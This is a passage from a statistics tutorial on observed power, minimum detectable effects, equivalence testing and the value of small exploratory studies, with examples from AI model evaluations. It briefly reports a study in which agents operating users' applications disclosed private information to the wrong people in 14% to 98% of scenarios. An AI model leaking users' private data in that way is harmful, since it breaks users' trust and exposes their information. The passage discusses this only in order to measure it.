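where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard bell-curve value lies below x. The p-value depends on the same z and on nothing else.

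| p-value | Observed power |
|---|---|
| 0.001 | 91% |
| 0.01 | 73% |
| 0.05 | 50% |
| 0.20 | 25% |
| 0.50 | 10% |

Every nonsignificant result has an observed power below about 50%, so citing low observed power to explain a null result only repeats that the result was null.

*Capable but Careless* (Goel and Gurevych, 2026) tests whether agents that operate a user's applications disclose private information to the wrong people. It reports "retrospective power" above 99.7% for its four main comparisons. This figure is harmless but unnecessary for comparing the best and worst agents, which leaked information in 14% and 98% of scenarios.

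Goel and Gurevych's minimum detectable effects are more useful because these depend on the design. With 117 scenarios per agent, they give a detectable difference of 11.7 percentage points. That figure is right for comparing one agent with a fixed rate, but it is too optimistic for the test they name, which compares two independent proportions and would need a difference of about 16 points. Since all agents faced the same scenarios, a paired analysis could bring the detectable difference back to about 11.7 points if the correlation between agents were about 0.5. Goel and Gurevych rightly treat their subgroups of 18 to 75 scenarios as descriptive, and they don't present nonsignificant differences as evidence that two conditions are equivalent.

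### Testing for "no effect"

Sometimes the laboratory hopes to find no effect, for example because it wants to keep using a cheap data source. A nonsignificant result from an ordinary test can't support that conclusion, because a small, noisy study can easily miss a real effect. An equivalence test instead requires evidence that any difference is small. The laboratory sets a margin in advance, which is the largest difference it would consider harmless. It then tests the hypothesis that the true difference is above the margin and the hypothesis that it is below minus the margin. If it can reject both at the 5% level, it can claim equivalence within the margin. Equivalently, it can check that the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between minus the margin and the margin.

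With six copies in each group, the 90% interval extends about 11.5 points to either side of the estimate. If the observed difference is 4 points, the interval runs from −7.5 to 15.5 points, which shows equivalence within 20 points but not within 10. The p-value of the ordinary test would be about 0.5 whichever margin is used.

If the true difference is zero, this design has about 80% power to show equivalence within 20 points. For a margin of 10 points, the interval is usually too wide to show equivalence even if the two groups have the same average, so the laboratory would need about 22 copies in each group. If it only wants to rule out harm, it can drop the test for a fall in the rate and use about 16 copies per group.

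### When not to run the study

Suppose a rise of 10 points would justify buying cleaner data. A study with six copies in each group would detect that rise only 30% of the time. The most direct remedy is to use more copies, about 20 in each group. If that costs too much, the laboratory might use a smaller base model, though the claim would then be about the smaller model.

Several laboratories could also share the work. If four of them each train six clean and six flawed copies of the same base model under one protocol, they can detect a difference of about 9 points by combining their data. Kohavi and colleagues pooled three experiments with more than 7 million users and estimated a lift of 0.21%, with a p-value of 0.08. Their most powerful single experiment had only 39% power to detect a lift that small. Pooling requires the laboratories to agree on prompts and grading first. If they use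 different base models, they can estimate the average effect for those models, but they have only four units for drawing conclusions about models in general.

The laboratory can also change the question. It could describe the twelve copies and give an interval without testing for an effect. Or it could ask whether a dangerous behavior can occur at all, since one reproduced failure is enough to show that it can.

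### The case for small exploratory studies

A study can be useful for a decision even if it rarely reaches significance. If the true effect is 10 points, the six-against-six comparison gets the direction of the effect right about 94% of the time. A laboratory that must choose between two data sources at the same price, and has no other information, would do well to pick the one with the lower observed rate. Waiting for significance makes sense only if a wrong change would do more harm than a missed improvement.

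Small studies also reveal faults in the grading, show how much copies vary and detect very large effects. When units are expensive, requiring every study to have at least 80% power would prevent much of this learning. If laboratories publish all their small studies, others can combine them later.

The main argument against small studies is that if laboratories publish only the significant results, the published effects will be exaggerated and many will be false. Kohavi and colleagues note that at several companies, only about 10% of website experiments succeed, which implies that about 22% of significant improvements are false positives even with 80% power. With 12% power, the same calculation gives about two thirds. Nobody knows the success rate for AI evaluations, so these percentages may not apply to them, but lower power still increases the share of significant results that are false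 positives.

The exaggeration also makes follow-up studies too small. In the earlier example where the true effect was 10 points, significant estimates averaged 15.5. A laboratory that plans its next study to detect 15.5 points with 80% power will train fewer than half the copies it needs, and will have only about 44% power to detect the true effect. It should use the exploratory study to estimate the noise, and make the next study large enough to detect the smallest effect that matters.

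These objections are strong reasons not to treat a small study as confirmation. A laboratory can still reasonably run one if it calls the study exploratory from the start, publishes the result whatever it is, and doesn't choose which findings to report based on statistical significance.
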